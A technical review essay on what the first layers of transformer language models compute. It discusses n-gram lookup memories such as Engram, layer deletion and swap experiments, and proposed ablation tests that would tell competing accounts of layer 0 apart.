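A table with one row per token has the same entry for "iens" in "sapiens" and in "Aliens". In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a table for sequences of two or three tokens, known as n-grams. They call the module Engram in their preprint and Deep Sparse Embedding in the ACL 2026 conference version.

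Cheng and colleagues motivate their approach with an example from earlier research. A model is given the text "Diana, Princess of Wales", and researchers translate the vector at "Wales" into words after each layer. In the first two layers, the translation describes a country in the United Kingdom. It then describes a royal title, and it doesn't describe Diana herself until the sixth layer. Cheng and colleagues argue that the model uses several layers to rebuild something it could have looked up.

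Engram looks up a phrase in two steps. It first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capitals or a leading space, which shrinks a vocabulary of 129,280 entries by 23%. The remaining tokens can still form nearly 10 billion pairs and about a quadrillion triples, far too many to give each its own row in the table. The second step therefore uses a hash function, a fixed piece of arithmetic, to turn each pair or triple into a row number, and different phrases can share a row.

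To limit the confusion, Engram uses eight hash functions for pairs and eight for triples, each with its own table. If a table had a million rows, about 10,000 possible pairs would share each one, but two pairs would almost never share all eight of their rows. Joining the sixteen retrieved vectors end to end gives the memory vector at position $i$:

$$m_i = \mathrm{concat}_{n,k}\; E_{n,k}\big[\varphi_{n,k}(t'_{i-n+1},\ldots,t'_i)\big], \qquad n \in \{2,3\},\quad k = 1,\ldots,8$$

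Here $t'$ is a token after merging, $\varphi_{n,k}$ is a hash function and $E_{n,k}$ is its table. At "iens" in "Homo sapiens", the module looks up the pair ("_sap", "iens") and the triple ("Homo", "_sap", "iens").

The retrieved vector may be wrong for the context, because of a shared row or because the phrase has several meanings. A gate between 0 and 1 therefore scales it before it enters the residual stream:

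$$g_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x_i)\cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(m_iW_K)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + g_i\,m_iW_V$$

RMSNorm is a version of LayerNorm that doesn't subtract the mean. It gives both vectors a length of about $\sqrt{d}$, so if we ignore its learned scales, the fraction equals $\sqrt{d}$ times their cosine similarity. With $d = 2{,}560$, as in the main experiments, a similarity of 0.05 between the stream and the memory opens the gate to 0.93, which lets nearly everything through, and a similarity of −0.05 closes it to 0.07.

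The formula omits the model's four parallel residual streams, each with its own gate, and a short convolution that mixes the gated vector with those from three, six and nine positions earlier. The convolution lets Engram use slightly more than the last three tokens, though removing it hardly raised the loss.

### The comparison at equal size

Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers have many small MLPs, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token. The baseline had 72 experts per layer. They gave Engram-27B 55 and used the freed parameters for a 5.7-billion-parameter memory attached at layers 1 and 14. Both models had 30 layers and 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion of those parameters per token, and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order.

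| Test | Baseline | Engram-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss (lower is better) | 1.634 | 1.622 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| MATH | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| Finding several planted items in a long text | 84.2 | 97.0 |
| Tracking variables through a long text | 77.0 | 89.0 |

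(The preprint's abstract puts the MMLU gain at 3.4 points. The detailed results give 3.0, and 3.4 is the gain on a revised version of the test, MMLU-Redux.)

The gains on factual questions are surprisingly small for something designed to store knowledge. Cheng and colleagues think the table saves the early layers work, leaving more depth for reasoning and more attention for distant text. An earlier checkpoint of Engram-27B, with the same pre-training loss as the baseline, also scored 97.0 after the same long-text training, so the long-text result doesn't depend on Engram-27B being the better model overall. However, that checkpoint did slightly worse than the baseline at finding a single planted item (97.6 against 100).

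When a model's total size is fixed, enlarging the lookup table helps only up to a point. In smaller models with about 10 billion parameters, giving the table around a fifth of the parameters that are idle on any given token lowered the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109. Giving it much more raised the loss again. A table can take over part of what the experts do, but the model still needs most of its experts.

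### Do shallow layers come to resemble deeper ones?

Cheng and colleagues tested their explanation in two ways. First, they multiplied the residual stream after each layer by the output matrix, as if the model ended there, and compared the resulting prediction with the final one. The early layers' predictions were closer to the final one in Engram than in the baseline.

This fits the idea that Engram finishes recognising phrases sooner, but it also has a simpler explanation. The last two or three tokens are often enough to predict the next one, so the memory could add information about likely next tokens directly to the residual stream. The early prediction would then improve even if the later layers had as much work left.

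The second test compared layers between the two models. For many named entities, the team took the vectors at the entity's last token and used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when two layers agree about which inputs are similar to each other. For each Engram layer $j$, they then picked the five most similar baseline layers and averaged their numbers, weighted by similarity:

$$a_j = \frac{\sum_{i \in I_j} S_{ij}\, i}{\sum_{i \in I_j} S_{ij}}$$

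Here $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between baseline layer $i$ and Engram layer $j$, and $I_j$ is the set of five baseline layers used to compute $a_j$. If each Engram layer did the same work as the baseline layer at the same depth, $a_j$ should be close to $j$. Instead, layer 4 of Engram-27B matched about layer 11 of the baseline, and many other Engram layers also matched deeper baseline layers.

Averaging produces some shift at the bottom of the model. If we compared a model with itself, the five layers most similar to layer 0 would probably be layers 0 to 4, whose average is 2. Averaging can't explain the result for layer 4, which has enough neighbours on both sides.

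The choice of text matters more, because named entities are the kind of phrase an n-gram table can store. A seven-layer head start on "Alexander the Great" may not carry over to ordinary sentences. Similar vectors also don't show that two layers compute the same thing. A table that gives each entity a distinctive vector could make an early layer resemble a later one on this test, although the early layer lacks much of what the later one contains.

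### Where the memory works best

To find the best position, Cheng and colleagues tested a single memory of 1.6 billion parameters at different depths in a smaller model with 12 layers. The loss was 1.808 without any memory and fell to its lowest, 1.770, when they placed the memory at the start of layer 1. Placing it before layer 0 gave a higher loss, and the benefit shrank as they moved it deeper. Splitting the memory between layers 1 and 5 lowered the loss very slightly further, to 1.768.

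Adding the memory at a deeper layer works less well because it saves fewer layers from having to rebuild phrases. Early placement also fits Busigin and Pinter's finding that Llama 2-7B starts joining word pieces in layer 1, since the memory comes in just before this work and could replace it.

The poorer result from placing the module before layer 0 is more informative about the two accounts. There, the stream at "iens" contains only the embedding of "iens", so the gate can depend only on the last three tokens. Apart from its convolution, the module is then a fixed table of short phrases. After layer 0, the gate can also use information the heads have gathered from further back. Cheng and colleagues conclude that one round of attention gives the gate enough context to work well. If they are right, layer 0 already supplies useful information about the surrounding text, which neither version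 of the cleanup account includes.

However, moving the memory past layer 0 also moves it past the first MLP. The gate might work better simply because it receives the extended embedding instead of the raw one. Cheng and colleagues also point out that the four residual streams have had little chance to diverge before layer 0, so four separate gates can't do much there. Computing the gate from the context-free part of layer 0's output would help separate these explanations. If the memory worked just as well, the gate wouldn't need context from layer 0.

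Other experiments do suggest that context matters to the gate. Removing it was among the three most harmful changes the team made to the module. In sample texts, the gates opened at the end of phrases such as "the Milky Way" and "By the way", though the team showed only the gates that best matched such patterns.

### What happens without the memory

Cheng and colleagues also switched off the memory's output in a trained model. Scores on factual tests fell to between 29% and 44% of their normal level, with TriviaQA the lowest, while reading comprehension scores stayed at 81% to 93% of theirs. The team acknowledges that removing a component that later layers depend on can disrupt them in many ways. But general disruption should have lowered reading comprehension scores far more than this.

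Engram-27B is only slightly better than the baseline at factual questions, yet a model trained with the lookup table loses most of its ability to answer them when the table is turned off. The table seems to store facts that an ordinary model would store in its own layers, without adding many new ones. These results show that a table can take over this storage, but they don't show which layers of an ordinary model hold the facts, or that retrieving them is most of what its early layers do.

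The main comparison also did not replace any early layers. Engram-27B has fewer experts than the comparison model in almost every layer, but not in layer 0, which has an ordinary MLP in both models. Part of the memory is in layer 14, about halfway up, so some of the gains may be unrelated to early layers. The evidence for the claim about attention is indirect, because it comes from long-text scores rather than measurements of where the heads attend. Putting a table into an already trained model would be a more direct test.

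### Does it matter what the table contains?

A memory module adds weights at a particular point in a model and a new route into the residual stream, and either could help regardless of what the table holds. One control is to train the model with a table of fixed random numbers. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?*, using a transformer that produces images as sequences of tokens. They found that the random table worsened FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images, by only 0.10, and concluded that most of the benefit comes from the added route and little from the stored content.

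However, even a random table gives different n-grams different vectors, and the rest of the model can learn what each vector stands for. So the control shows that the model can work without learned entries, but the model may still use the random vectors to identify the most recent n-gram.

In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced the image tokens used for the lookup with those of a different image. The predictions changed by almost the same amount whether that image showed the same kind of object (a KL divergence of 0.215) or another kind (0.216). They take this as evidence against retrieval, but hash functions send similar n-grams to unrelated rows, so even a related image would mostly fetch the wrong entries.

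Their results on the gate are harder to dismiss. Fixing it at 0.10 everywhere gave slightly better images than the learned gate, while setting it to zero ruined them. The model therefore depended on the module but gained nothing from adjusting the gate to the context. This may be because images have fewer recurring patterns like the fixed phrases in text. In these experiments, every version with a memory also did worse than a plain model of the same size. No one seems to have published the random-table control for a language model.

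### Replications and other enlarged embeddings

DeepSeek, where several of Engram's designers work, has since used the design in a larger project. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram modules at the same two positions as Engram-27B. This suggests the company found the design worthwhile, but it isn't a controlled replication.

An independent attempt to use n-gram memories failed. In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) trained two language models with them, and in both the gates closed during training. Deleting the larger model's 1.77-billion-parameter table changed the loss by less than 0.001.

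The models differ from Engram-27B in ways that might explain this. Most of their layers use Mamba-2, an alternative to attention that includes a convolution over four neighbouring tokens, so they could recognise short phrases with little computation and without a table. The training program also didn't use the optimizer (the rule for updating weights) that Vollmer had chosen, and Vollmer warns that every conclusion about the architecture is conditional on this mistake. The result still shows that a model doesn't always use a phrase table when it has one.

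OverEncoding, a 2025 method from other researchers, enlarges the embeddings themselves by averaging n-gram vectors with the ordinary token embedding before layer 0. Cheng and colleagues found that this also improved as the table grew, but that Engram gained much more from the same amount of memory. This agrees with their finding about position, though the two methods differ in several other ways, including the gate.

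Later versions of Engram change how the table stores its entries. *Memory Grafting* (2026) builds the memory offline, and *FactorEngram* (2026) assembles entries from shared factors that the model can weight separately. *Tensorizing Engram* (2026) compared two ways of enlarging the memory. Adding hash functions, each with its own table, lowered the loss only modestly. Enlarging a set of components that token pairs and triples share lowered it more consistently.

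Sharing components between entries helps, which bears on whether early layers look words up or compose them. If phrases were unrelated facts, sharing should bring little benefit. The result suggests that even a memory for fixed phrases works better when it builds part of each entry from smaller pieces. Ordinary early layers may do the same when they join "_sap" and "iens".

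## What happens when early layers are deleted or swapped

A more direct way to find out what an early layer contributes is to remove it from an ordinary trained model and measure how much worse the predictions get. Lad and colleagues did this layer by layer, and their results provide much of the evidence for treating the first layer as part of the embedding. The predictions get much worse, but it is hard to say why.

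### Removing and reordering single layers

The June 2025 revision of their paper covers 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It reports the deletions and swaps in most detail for four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The team ran the altered models, without retraining them, on a million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text.

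Write $f_\ell$ for what layer $\ell$ adds to the residual stream. Deleting the layer sets this to zero, so the stream passes the gap unchanged. Swapping it with its neighbour keeps both layers but runs them in the wrong order:

$$\text{deletion: } x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell \qquad\qquad \text{swap: } y = x_\ell + f_{\ell+1}(x_\ell), \quad x_{\ell+2} = y + f_\ell(y)$$

Deleting a layer or swapping two layers did little harm away from the two ends of the model. The altered models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy in predicting the most likely next token, and swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one.

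Changing the first layer was catastrophic in every model, whatever its size or family, so the 72–95% range can't include those results. The altered models spread their probability thinly over many tokens rather than getting stuck on one. The effect of swapping the last two layers varied more between families. In some models it was about as harmful as changing the first layer, while GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

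Lad and colleagues plot these results but don't tabulate them. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) gives numbers for a related test on GPT-2 Medium. The test copies one layer's weights into another layer's place, so the first layer runs twice and the second doesn't run at all. Garcia measured the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions in both directions and kept the larger value. It was 2.60 for layers 0 and 1, and below 0.10 for the other 22 pairs of neighbouring layers. A divergence of 2.60 means that the intact model gives a typical next token about 13 times the probability that the altered model does, compared with about 1.1 times at 0.10.

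Because Garcia keeps only the worse direction, the figure doesn't show whether the harm comes from losing layer 0 or from running it again in place of layer 1. (Garcia also writes that every pair involving the last layer exceeds 2.0, which contradicts the count of 22, but the two statements agree about layer 0.)

### Attention to nearby tokens

To explain why the first layers are so sensitive, Lad and colleagues measured how much each layer attends to nearby tokens, including the previous five, averaged over all heads in the layer and all positions in the text. Attention to nearby tokens was strong in early layers and weakened with depth. In one of the first three layers of Pythia-2.8B, they also found a head that attends from the last token of a four-token word mainly to its first token. The head didn't show this pattern on random tokens that formed no word.

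Lad and colleagues propose that models work in four stages, starting with detokenization in the early layers. The next layers build features of meaning, and from about the middle of the model, layers turn these features into candidates for the next token. The last layers suppress unlikely candidates. They say the boundaries between stages are approximate and that a single layer may take part in several stages.

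The attention measure is weaker evidence for the first stage than it looks. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, point out that falling attention to the previous five tokens might only mean that later heads attend further back or to more tokens. Attention sinks could also contribute to the fall. In most layers of GPT-2 small, the first position receives more than half of all attention, which would cut the share for the previous five tokens by more than half even if the heads divided the remainder exactly as before.

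An average over heads also hides differences between them, such as the one between the word-joining and contextual heads in GPT-2 small's layer 0.

### Is the first layer an extension of the embedding?

Lad and colleagues describe the first layer as "an extension of the embedding" and "only a function of the current token". They also say that deleting it leaves the rest of the network without access to "the instant context". A layer that used only the current token would have no context to pass on, unless "instant context" just means the current token.

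"The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs: Stages of Inference?" lists catastrophic sensitivity to deletion as a sign of detokenization, the first of its four stages, which by definition involves several tokens. The same result therefore counts as evidence for two claims that are in tension, that the first layer works on one token and that the early layers combine several.

The two claims are compatible if layer 0 enriches single tokens and layer 1 starts to join them, which is roughly what Busigin and Pinter found for split words in Llama 2-7B. But then the damage from deleting layer 0 isn't evidence for detokenization. Layer 0 also has attention heads in all of these models, so its output can't literally be "only a function of the current token". The claim makes more sense if it means that the context-free part of the output dominates, which deleting the layer can't test.

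After layer 0 is deleted, the model still has access to all the information in the text, because the residual stream contains every token's raw embedding and the heads in layer 1 and above can still attend to earlier tokens. But the model has lost a step of processing, so every later layer has to work with vectors unlike any it received in training.

### Why severe damage fits both accounts

Deleting layer 0 removes part of layer 1's usual input, whether layer 0 mainly enriches tokens or mainly computes results from several of them. Layer 1 then passes abnormal output to layer 2, and the errors build up through the model.

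A layer could seem essential when deleted even if it computed nothing from the text. Suppose layer 0 added the same fixed vector at every position of every text. The vector would carry no information about the text, but the later layers would have been trained with it present, so removing it could ruin the predictions.

LayerNorm can make deleting layer 0 more disruptive. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a token's embedding has length 1 and layer 0 adds a perpendicular vector of length 10. LayerNorm normally rescales their sum to a standard length, which leaves the embedding component at about a tenth of that length. If layer 0 is deleted, LayerNorm rescales the embedding alone to the standard length, so layer 1 receives it at about ten times its usual strength.

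Garcia's results for Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, show how misleading deletion can be. The intact model had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 12.09. Deleting layer 1 raised this to 14.88, and deleting layers 1 and 2 raised it to 63.20. But deleting layers 1, 2 and 3 raised it to only 25.60.

Deleting layer 3 can't restore anything that layers 1 and 2 computed, so layer 3 was most likely responding badly to its abnormal input and making the output worse. Most of the damage from deleting layers 1 and 2 would then come from how later layers respond to their absence, and the total damage would greatly overstate how much the two layers contribute.

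Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, studied the same problem more systematically by testing about 53,000 pruned models from four families, both with the gap left open and with a linear map added to repair it. Removing layers from separate parts of the model worked best without the repair, while removing a single continuous block worked best with it. Methods that chose layers without considering the repair missed the best repaired model by up to 189%. Some of the harm from a plain deletion therefore comes from a mismatch that a simple correction can fix, and the amount varies with the layers removed.

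### What each kind of ablation removes

Lad and colleagues set the deleted layer's output to zero to make deletions easier to compare with swaps. Other replacements keep more of the output. The table separates the average output over all text from the rest of the context-free part, because the average is the same for every token.

| Replacement for layer 0's output | Average over all text | Rest of the context-free part | Local and wide-context parts |
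|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Average over all text | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| Output for a different token in another text | Kept | From the wrong token | From the wrong text |
| Output for the same token and position in another text | Kept | Kept | From the wrong text |

Using the average solves the problem of the fixed vector, but the result still isn't a normal input for layer 1. If $\bar f$ is the average output, then

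$$\mathbb{E}\,|f|^2 = |\bar f|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,|f - \bar f|^2$$

so the average is shorter than a typical output. If the last term makes up three-quarters of the total, the average has only half the typical length, and LayerNorm gives the raw embedding more weight than usual.

Output vectors taken from another text have a normal length but carry false information. If they come from a different token, the stream would contain the embedding of "iens" and the enrichment of, for example, "the", which could disrupt later layers more than no enrichment at all. Of the four interventions in the table, only the last leaves the context-free part unchanged, so only it tests whether later layers need the information layer 0 takes from other tokens.

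Removing only the attention or only the MLP would also help show which of them accounts for a layer's effect, though how much it helps depends on the model. In GPT-2, removing the first attention block also changes the MLP's output. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so removing layer 0's attention leaves that layer's MLP output unchanged, which makes the comparison cleaner.

Most published figures for parts of layer 0 are for the MLP. Ablations in Nabeshima's four-layer model, Llama 2-7B and GPT-2 small all showed that the MLP matters, but each used a different measure. There seem to be no comparable figures for layer 0's attention on ordinary text, and no study that tests all these variants on one model.

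### Newer models

Studies of newer models mostly confirm that deleting early layers does more damage than deleting middle ones, but few report results for layer 0 separately. Garcia deleted different layers from Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and from Qwen3-8B. None of the deletions below includes layer 0.

| Model | Layers deleted | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 24.1% |
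| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 20.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2, 3 and 5 | 489.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9, 10 and 11 | 39.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17, 18 and 19 | 11.2% |

Deleting layer 6 of Qwen3-8B did three times as much damage as deleting layer 1, so the damage doesn't simply decline with depth. Layer 6 might create a signal that many later heads depend on, as GPT-2's first MLP does for the attention sink, but this is only a guess.

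Deleting layers 2, 3 and 5 of Llama-3.1-8B did about twelve times as much damage as deleting three layers picked at random, even though a standard pruning score had marked them as safe to remove. The score, Block Influence, is used to find the layers that change the residual stream least. An early layer can therefore make a small change to the stream that matters a great deal later, like the weak trace of a word's first piece that attention writes in layer 1 of Llama 2-7B.

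Csordás and colleagues looked at how a missing layer affects the layers above it, and not only the final prediction. They skipped layer $s$ and measured the relative change in what each later layer $l$ adds to the stream:

$$\frac{\lVert f_l - \bar f_l \rVert}{\lVert f_l \rVert}$$

where $\bar f_l$ is layer $l$'s output in the run without layer $s$. They took the largest change over all positions and prompts, because a model may need some layers only rarely. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 70B on ten school-level maths problems, with further results for other Llama and Qwen models. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later layers' outputs much more than skipping one in the second half.

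A second version of the experiment skipped the layer only up to some point in the text and measured the effect only after that point. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model then had almost no effect, except for a few layers near the very top. The effect of skipping an early layer can reach later tokens only through attention, so later tokens do use what the early layers wrote at earlier positions. This doesn't show whether the early layers wrote enriched single tokens or results computed from several tokens.

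Csordás and colleagues also interpret the first layer in nearly the opposite way to Lad and colleagues. They found that its output is almost perpendicular to the stream it is added to, and suggest that it is "primarily integrating context from neighboring tokens". By their own explanation, though, a perpendicular output means only that the layer writes something new. An MLP that rewrote each token in new directions, without using information from any other token, could give the same result. Neither the deletions nor the angles can show which interpretation is right.

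*Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) tested how much layers depend on the ones just before them by running neighbouring layers in parallel. Doing this from layer 4 to layer 29 of a 32-layer model cut its depth to 19 and raised perplexity by only 2.9 points. The result fits the pattern of robust middle layers, but it provides little evidence about the first few layers, which still ran in sequence.

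Protein language models read chains of amino acids and usually treat each amino acid as one token, so they have no split words to repair. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports that skipping early-to-middle layers has the largest effect on later computation in most of these models too, and repairing split words can't be the reason there. The exception is ESM3, where skipping the earliest layers has the weakest effect, so a transformer doesn't have to depend heavily on its first few layers.

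## Experiments that would separate the two accounts

Deleting layer 0 removes every part of its output, so the result fits both accounts. To separate them, a test has to change one part of the output and leave the rest alone, or trace a specific signal to the component that uses it. Researchers have published tests similar to most of those below, but mainly on very small models, other kinds of model or later layers. The versions for layer 0 of a full language model such as GPT-2 small are proposals.

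### Splitting the variance

The context-free, local and wide-context parts sum to the layer's output $f$. By the law of total variance, their variances also add up. If $s$ is the current token and its position, and $w$ is the five tokens before it, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid s]\big)}_{\text{context-free}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[f \mid s,w] \mid s)\big]}_{\text{local}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid s,w)\big]}_{\text{wide-context}}$$

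Here, the variance of a vector is its average squared distance from its mean. The law is textbook statistics, but applying it to layer 0 in these three steps is a proposal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the total is 100. The averages for each combination of token and position account for 70, the five preceding tokens add 20, and text further back adds 10. Narrow cleanup predicts a context-free share close to 100, so this result would count against it. Broad cleanup predicts that the context-free and local shares add up to nearly 100, and that most of the local share comes from split words. The structured account predicts only that the local and wide-context shares aren't zero.

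Shares of variance can't settle the dispute, because a signal with a small share can still be easy to read. Suppose a head writes +1 along one direction when the current token has occurred before and −1 when it hasn't, and both happen equally often. This signal has a variance of 1, and suppose that is 1% of the total. If the other 99% is spread evenly over GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, each direction gets a variance of about 0.13, or a standard deviation of 0.36. A later head that reads only this direction would misclassify the token as repeated or new about 0.3% of the time, assuming the noise is normally distributed. The rest of the context-dependent variance could all go unread by later layers.

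The estimate also goes wrong when data are scarce. If a combination of token, position and window occurs once in the sample, its average is that one vector, so the estimated wide-context variance is zero. If each combination occurs twice, the estimate is on average half the true variance, so the 10 in the example would become 5. Half the average squared distance between pairs of outputs with the same token, position and window is an unbiased estimate of the wide-context variance for that combination.

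GPT-2's first position needs to be analyzed separately. Everything layer 0 adds there is context-free, and the massive activations make the vector unusually long. If it were 50 times as long as the others, it would contribute more than twice as much variance as the other 1,023 positions together, so this one position would make the context-free share look enormous.

Published measurements use a similar split but group the variance differently. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2023) divides the residual stream into an average for each position, an average for each text and a remainder. On OpenWebText, the ratio of the position part's largest singular value to that of the whole, averaged over layers, was 0.84 in GPT-2 and 0.14 in Llama 2. These ratios aren't shares of variance, but they suggest that position could account for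 much of the context-free share in GPT-2 and little of it in Llama 2, so an experiment should report token and position separately.

An older result seems to contradict narrow cleanup, but the way it was calculated may explain it. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) reported that in every layer of GPT-2 a single fixed vector explains, on average, less than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors. Ethayarajh got this figure by calculating the share of variance that one direction could explain for a given word, then subtracting the same share for randomly chosen words. GPT-2's vectors point in broadly similar directions, so the amount subtracted may be large. If it were 0.9, a layer that ignored context would score only 0.1. A few very large vectors from the first position could also bring the difference close to zero.

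*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) uses nearly the same ratio as the proposed test, but with a hidden task in place of the local window. Its ratio is the share of variance that the current token and the task don't explain. That share falls as the context grows and is smaller in later layers. So the method works layer by layer, at least when the experimenter knows which context is relevant.

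### Replacing the output with a table

A substitution test asks whether the model needs the context-dependent parts. We would run GPT-2 small on ordinary text and overwrite layer 0's output at every position with its average for that token and position. In a second run, we would use the average for the last three tokens. The usual score is the loss recovered,

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{mean}} - L_{\text{table}}}{L_{\text{mean}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

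where $L_{\text{mean}}$ is the loss when every position receives the same overall average. Narrow cleanup predicts that the single-token table recovers nearly everything. Broad cleanup predicts this for the three-token table, apart from some words with more than three pieces. On the structured account, even the three-token table should leave a clear loss, concentrated where researchers have already found early signals, such as repeated names.

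A high score can be misleading because losing layer 0 raises the loss so much. If the loss is 3.0 for the intact model, 7.0 with the overall average and 3.4 with the table, $R$ is 90%. But the remaining increase of 0.4 means that the intact model gives a typical next token about 1.5 times the probability that the altered model does, which is a serious drop in quality. The raw loss should therefore appear next to the percentage.

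The larger table also has far too many entries to fill from text. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 127 trillion sequences of three tokens, and most never occur. Entries can instead be calculated on demand by placing the three tokens after 50 random passages, running layer 0 on each, and averaging the results. This takes little compute because the other eleven layers don't have to run. The result differs slightly from an average over real occurrences. For example, "Pursuant to the" occurs mostly in legal documents, so averaging over its real occurrences includes some of the signal for legal text, while averaging over random passages doesn't. Calculating both averages would show how much this matters.

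Averages are also shorter than real outputs, though less so here than with one average for all text. With shares of 70%, 20% and 10% and an overall average of zero, the single-token average would have about 84% of the typical length, and the average for token and window about 95%. We could rescale the averages, or use a real output from another text with the same token at the same position. If the average did little harm and the output from another text did much more, that would suggest that later layers use the context and that false context causes errors. Under narrow cleanup, neither replacement should do much harm.

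### Autoencoders with a table for each token

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, built a related table into a sparse autoencoder. Their version rebuilds a vector $a$ at token $t$ as

$$\hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(a) + b_{\text{dec}} + T_t$$

where $f(a)$ now stands for the autoencoder's features and $T_t$ is a learned vector for the token. The features then only have to supply what the token alone doesn't. At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, this gave equally good reconstructions with about 25% fewer active features. In Pythia-1.4B, substituting the reconstruction at layer 12 raised the model's loss by 4.5%, compared with 7.6% without the table. At layer 20 the figures were 12.1% and 15.5%.

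A token's identity therefore still accounts for a good deal of its vector halfway through a model. Dooms and Wilhelm also estimate that 35–45% of the features in a standard autoencoder for GPT-2 mainly rebuild common single tokens. But they attribute this partly to the training data, where common tokens and phrases occur so often that an autoencoder gains by memorising them. The percentage therefore doesn't measure how much of the model's own computation is context-free. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) reports that even a newer autoencoder design that rewards similar features at neighbouring tokens learns to reproduce individual token vectors.

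Dooms and Wilhelm trained on layers 5 to 11 of GPT-2 small and on layers 12, 16 and 20 of Pythia-1.4B, so their results don't cover layer 0. Researchers could train the same design on layer 0's output and inspect the features to see which ones track the previous token, earlier copies or the topic. The design's table would estimate the context-free part of the output, apart from position, leaving the rest to those features.

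A transcoder would show more about the first MLP. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features describe the computation as well as the result. We could add the same kind of table to a transcoder for GPT-2's first MLP. The features left over should mostly be those that need position or the heads' output, and their input weights would show which heads they depend on. We could check the method on Pythia, whose first MLP depends only on the current token. The table alone should be able to reproduce that MLP's output exactly, so any leftover features would be artefacts of training.

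### Exchanging the distant text

To isolate the wide-context part, we can keep the last five tokens of a passage and replace everything before them with text from another document. We then run layer 0 on this spliced text and copy its output at the last five positions into a run on the original passage. The copied vectors differ from the originals only in the part that depends on distant text. The model's predictions should therefore stay the same under both cleanup accounts, but shift towards the other document under the structured account. For example, if the original passage is in British English and the replacement text is in American English, such a shift would make "color" more likely relative to "colour".

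The join between the two texts will usually make no sense, and this could disturb the model regardless of topic or dialect. A second splice controls for this: one replacement is another British text and the other is American. Both joins are equally abrupt, so only the difference between the two results counts.

A result of no change is harder to interpret. The heads above layer 0 can still attend to the original British words, so the model might work out the dialect again without using layer 0's information about it. We could restrict those heads to the last five tokens and the first position, which we would keep because so many of them use it as a sink. As long as both texts begin with the same token, the first position can't reveal which text follows. Distant text could then affect the prediction only through layer 0. If the difference between the two splices still disappeared, the wide-context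 part would be of no use to the model on this task.

Splicing already works in small models. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) examined what the two induction heads in layer 1 of a two-layer, attention-only transformer need from layer 0. The experiment used 100,000 samples of ordinary web text. It fed these heads selected inputs from the real text and took everything else from another text. A score of 100% means the same loss as the intact model at every token, and 0% means no improvement over taking all the heads' inputs from the other text.

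| Input to the induction heads | Standard induction circuit only | With all layer 0 heads reading one token |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 64% | 86% |
| Queries | 49% | 73% |
| Keys | 53% | 56% |
| All three together | 28% | 49% |

In the middle column, the induction heads' values and queries come directly from the embedding of the token at that position, and their keys come from the previous-token head. In the last column, the induction heads also receive every layer 0 head's output for a single token. That token is the one at the same position for values and queries, and the previous one for keys.

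The values and queries improve a great deal, as we would expect from narrow cleanup. Several layer 0 heads attend partly to the current token, and the induction heads have adapted to read the transformed token. The keys hardly improve, because they need more than one earlier token. The combined score rose to 55% when queries and keys could use the last three tokens. The same layer can therefore supply enriched tokens to one input of a head and a record of neighbouring tokens to another. However, this model has no MLPs, so we can't learn from this result what a first MLP would add.

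In a simpler comparison in GPT-2 small, Dooms and Wilhelm kept only the last few tokens and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting vectors and the originals. The last three tokens generally gave an adequate approximation throughout the network. But vectors from unrelated words can also have a high cosine similarity in GPT-2, and the small remaining difference could be the part that later heads use. Busigin and Pinter made the opposite swap in their paired words, changing the neighbouring piece and keeping the last one.

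### Fixing the attention pattern

If we set every content factor to 1, a layer 0 head would attend by its positional kernel alone. It would still mix in earlier tokens but could no longer weight them by content. The split into kernel and content factor comes from Gibson, but using it to intervene on the whole layer is a proposal.

The narrow cleanup account predicts almost no effect, and the broad one predicts harm mainly at words split into several tokens, since head 7 of GPT-2 small relies on matches such as "_sap" with "iens". The structured account predicts that head 5 would lose its ability to find earlier copies of a token, so the model should do worse on repeated names. The six contextual heads would still average over recent tokens, so most of the topic summary should survive. A small effect on the topic summary would therefore not count against the contextual circuit.

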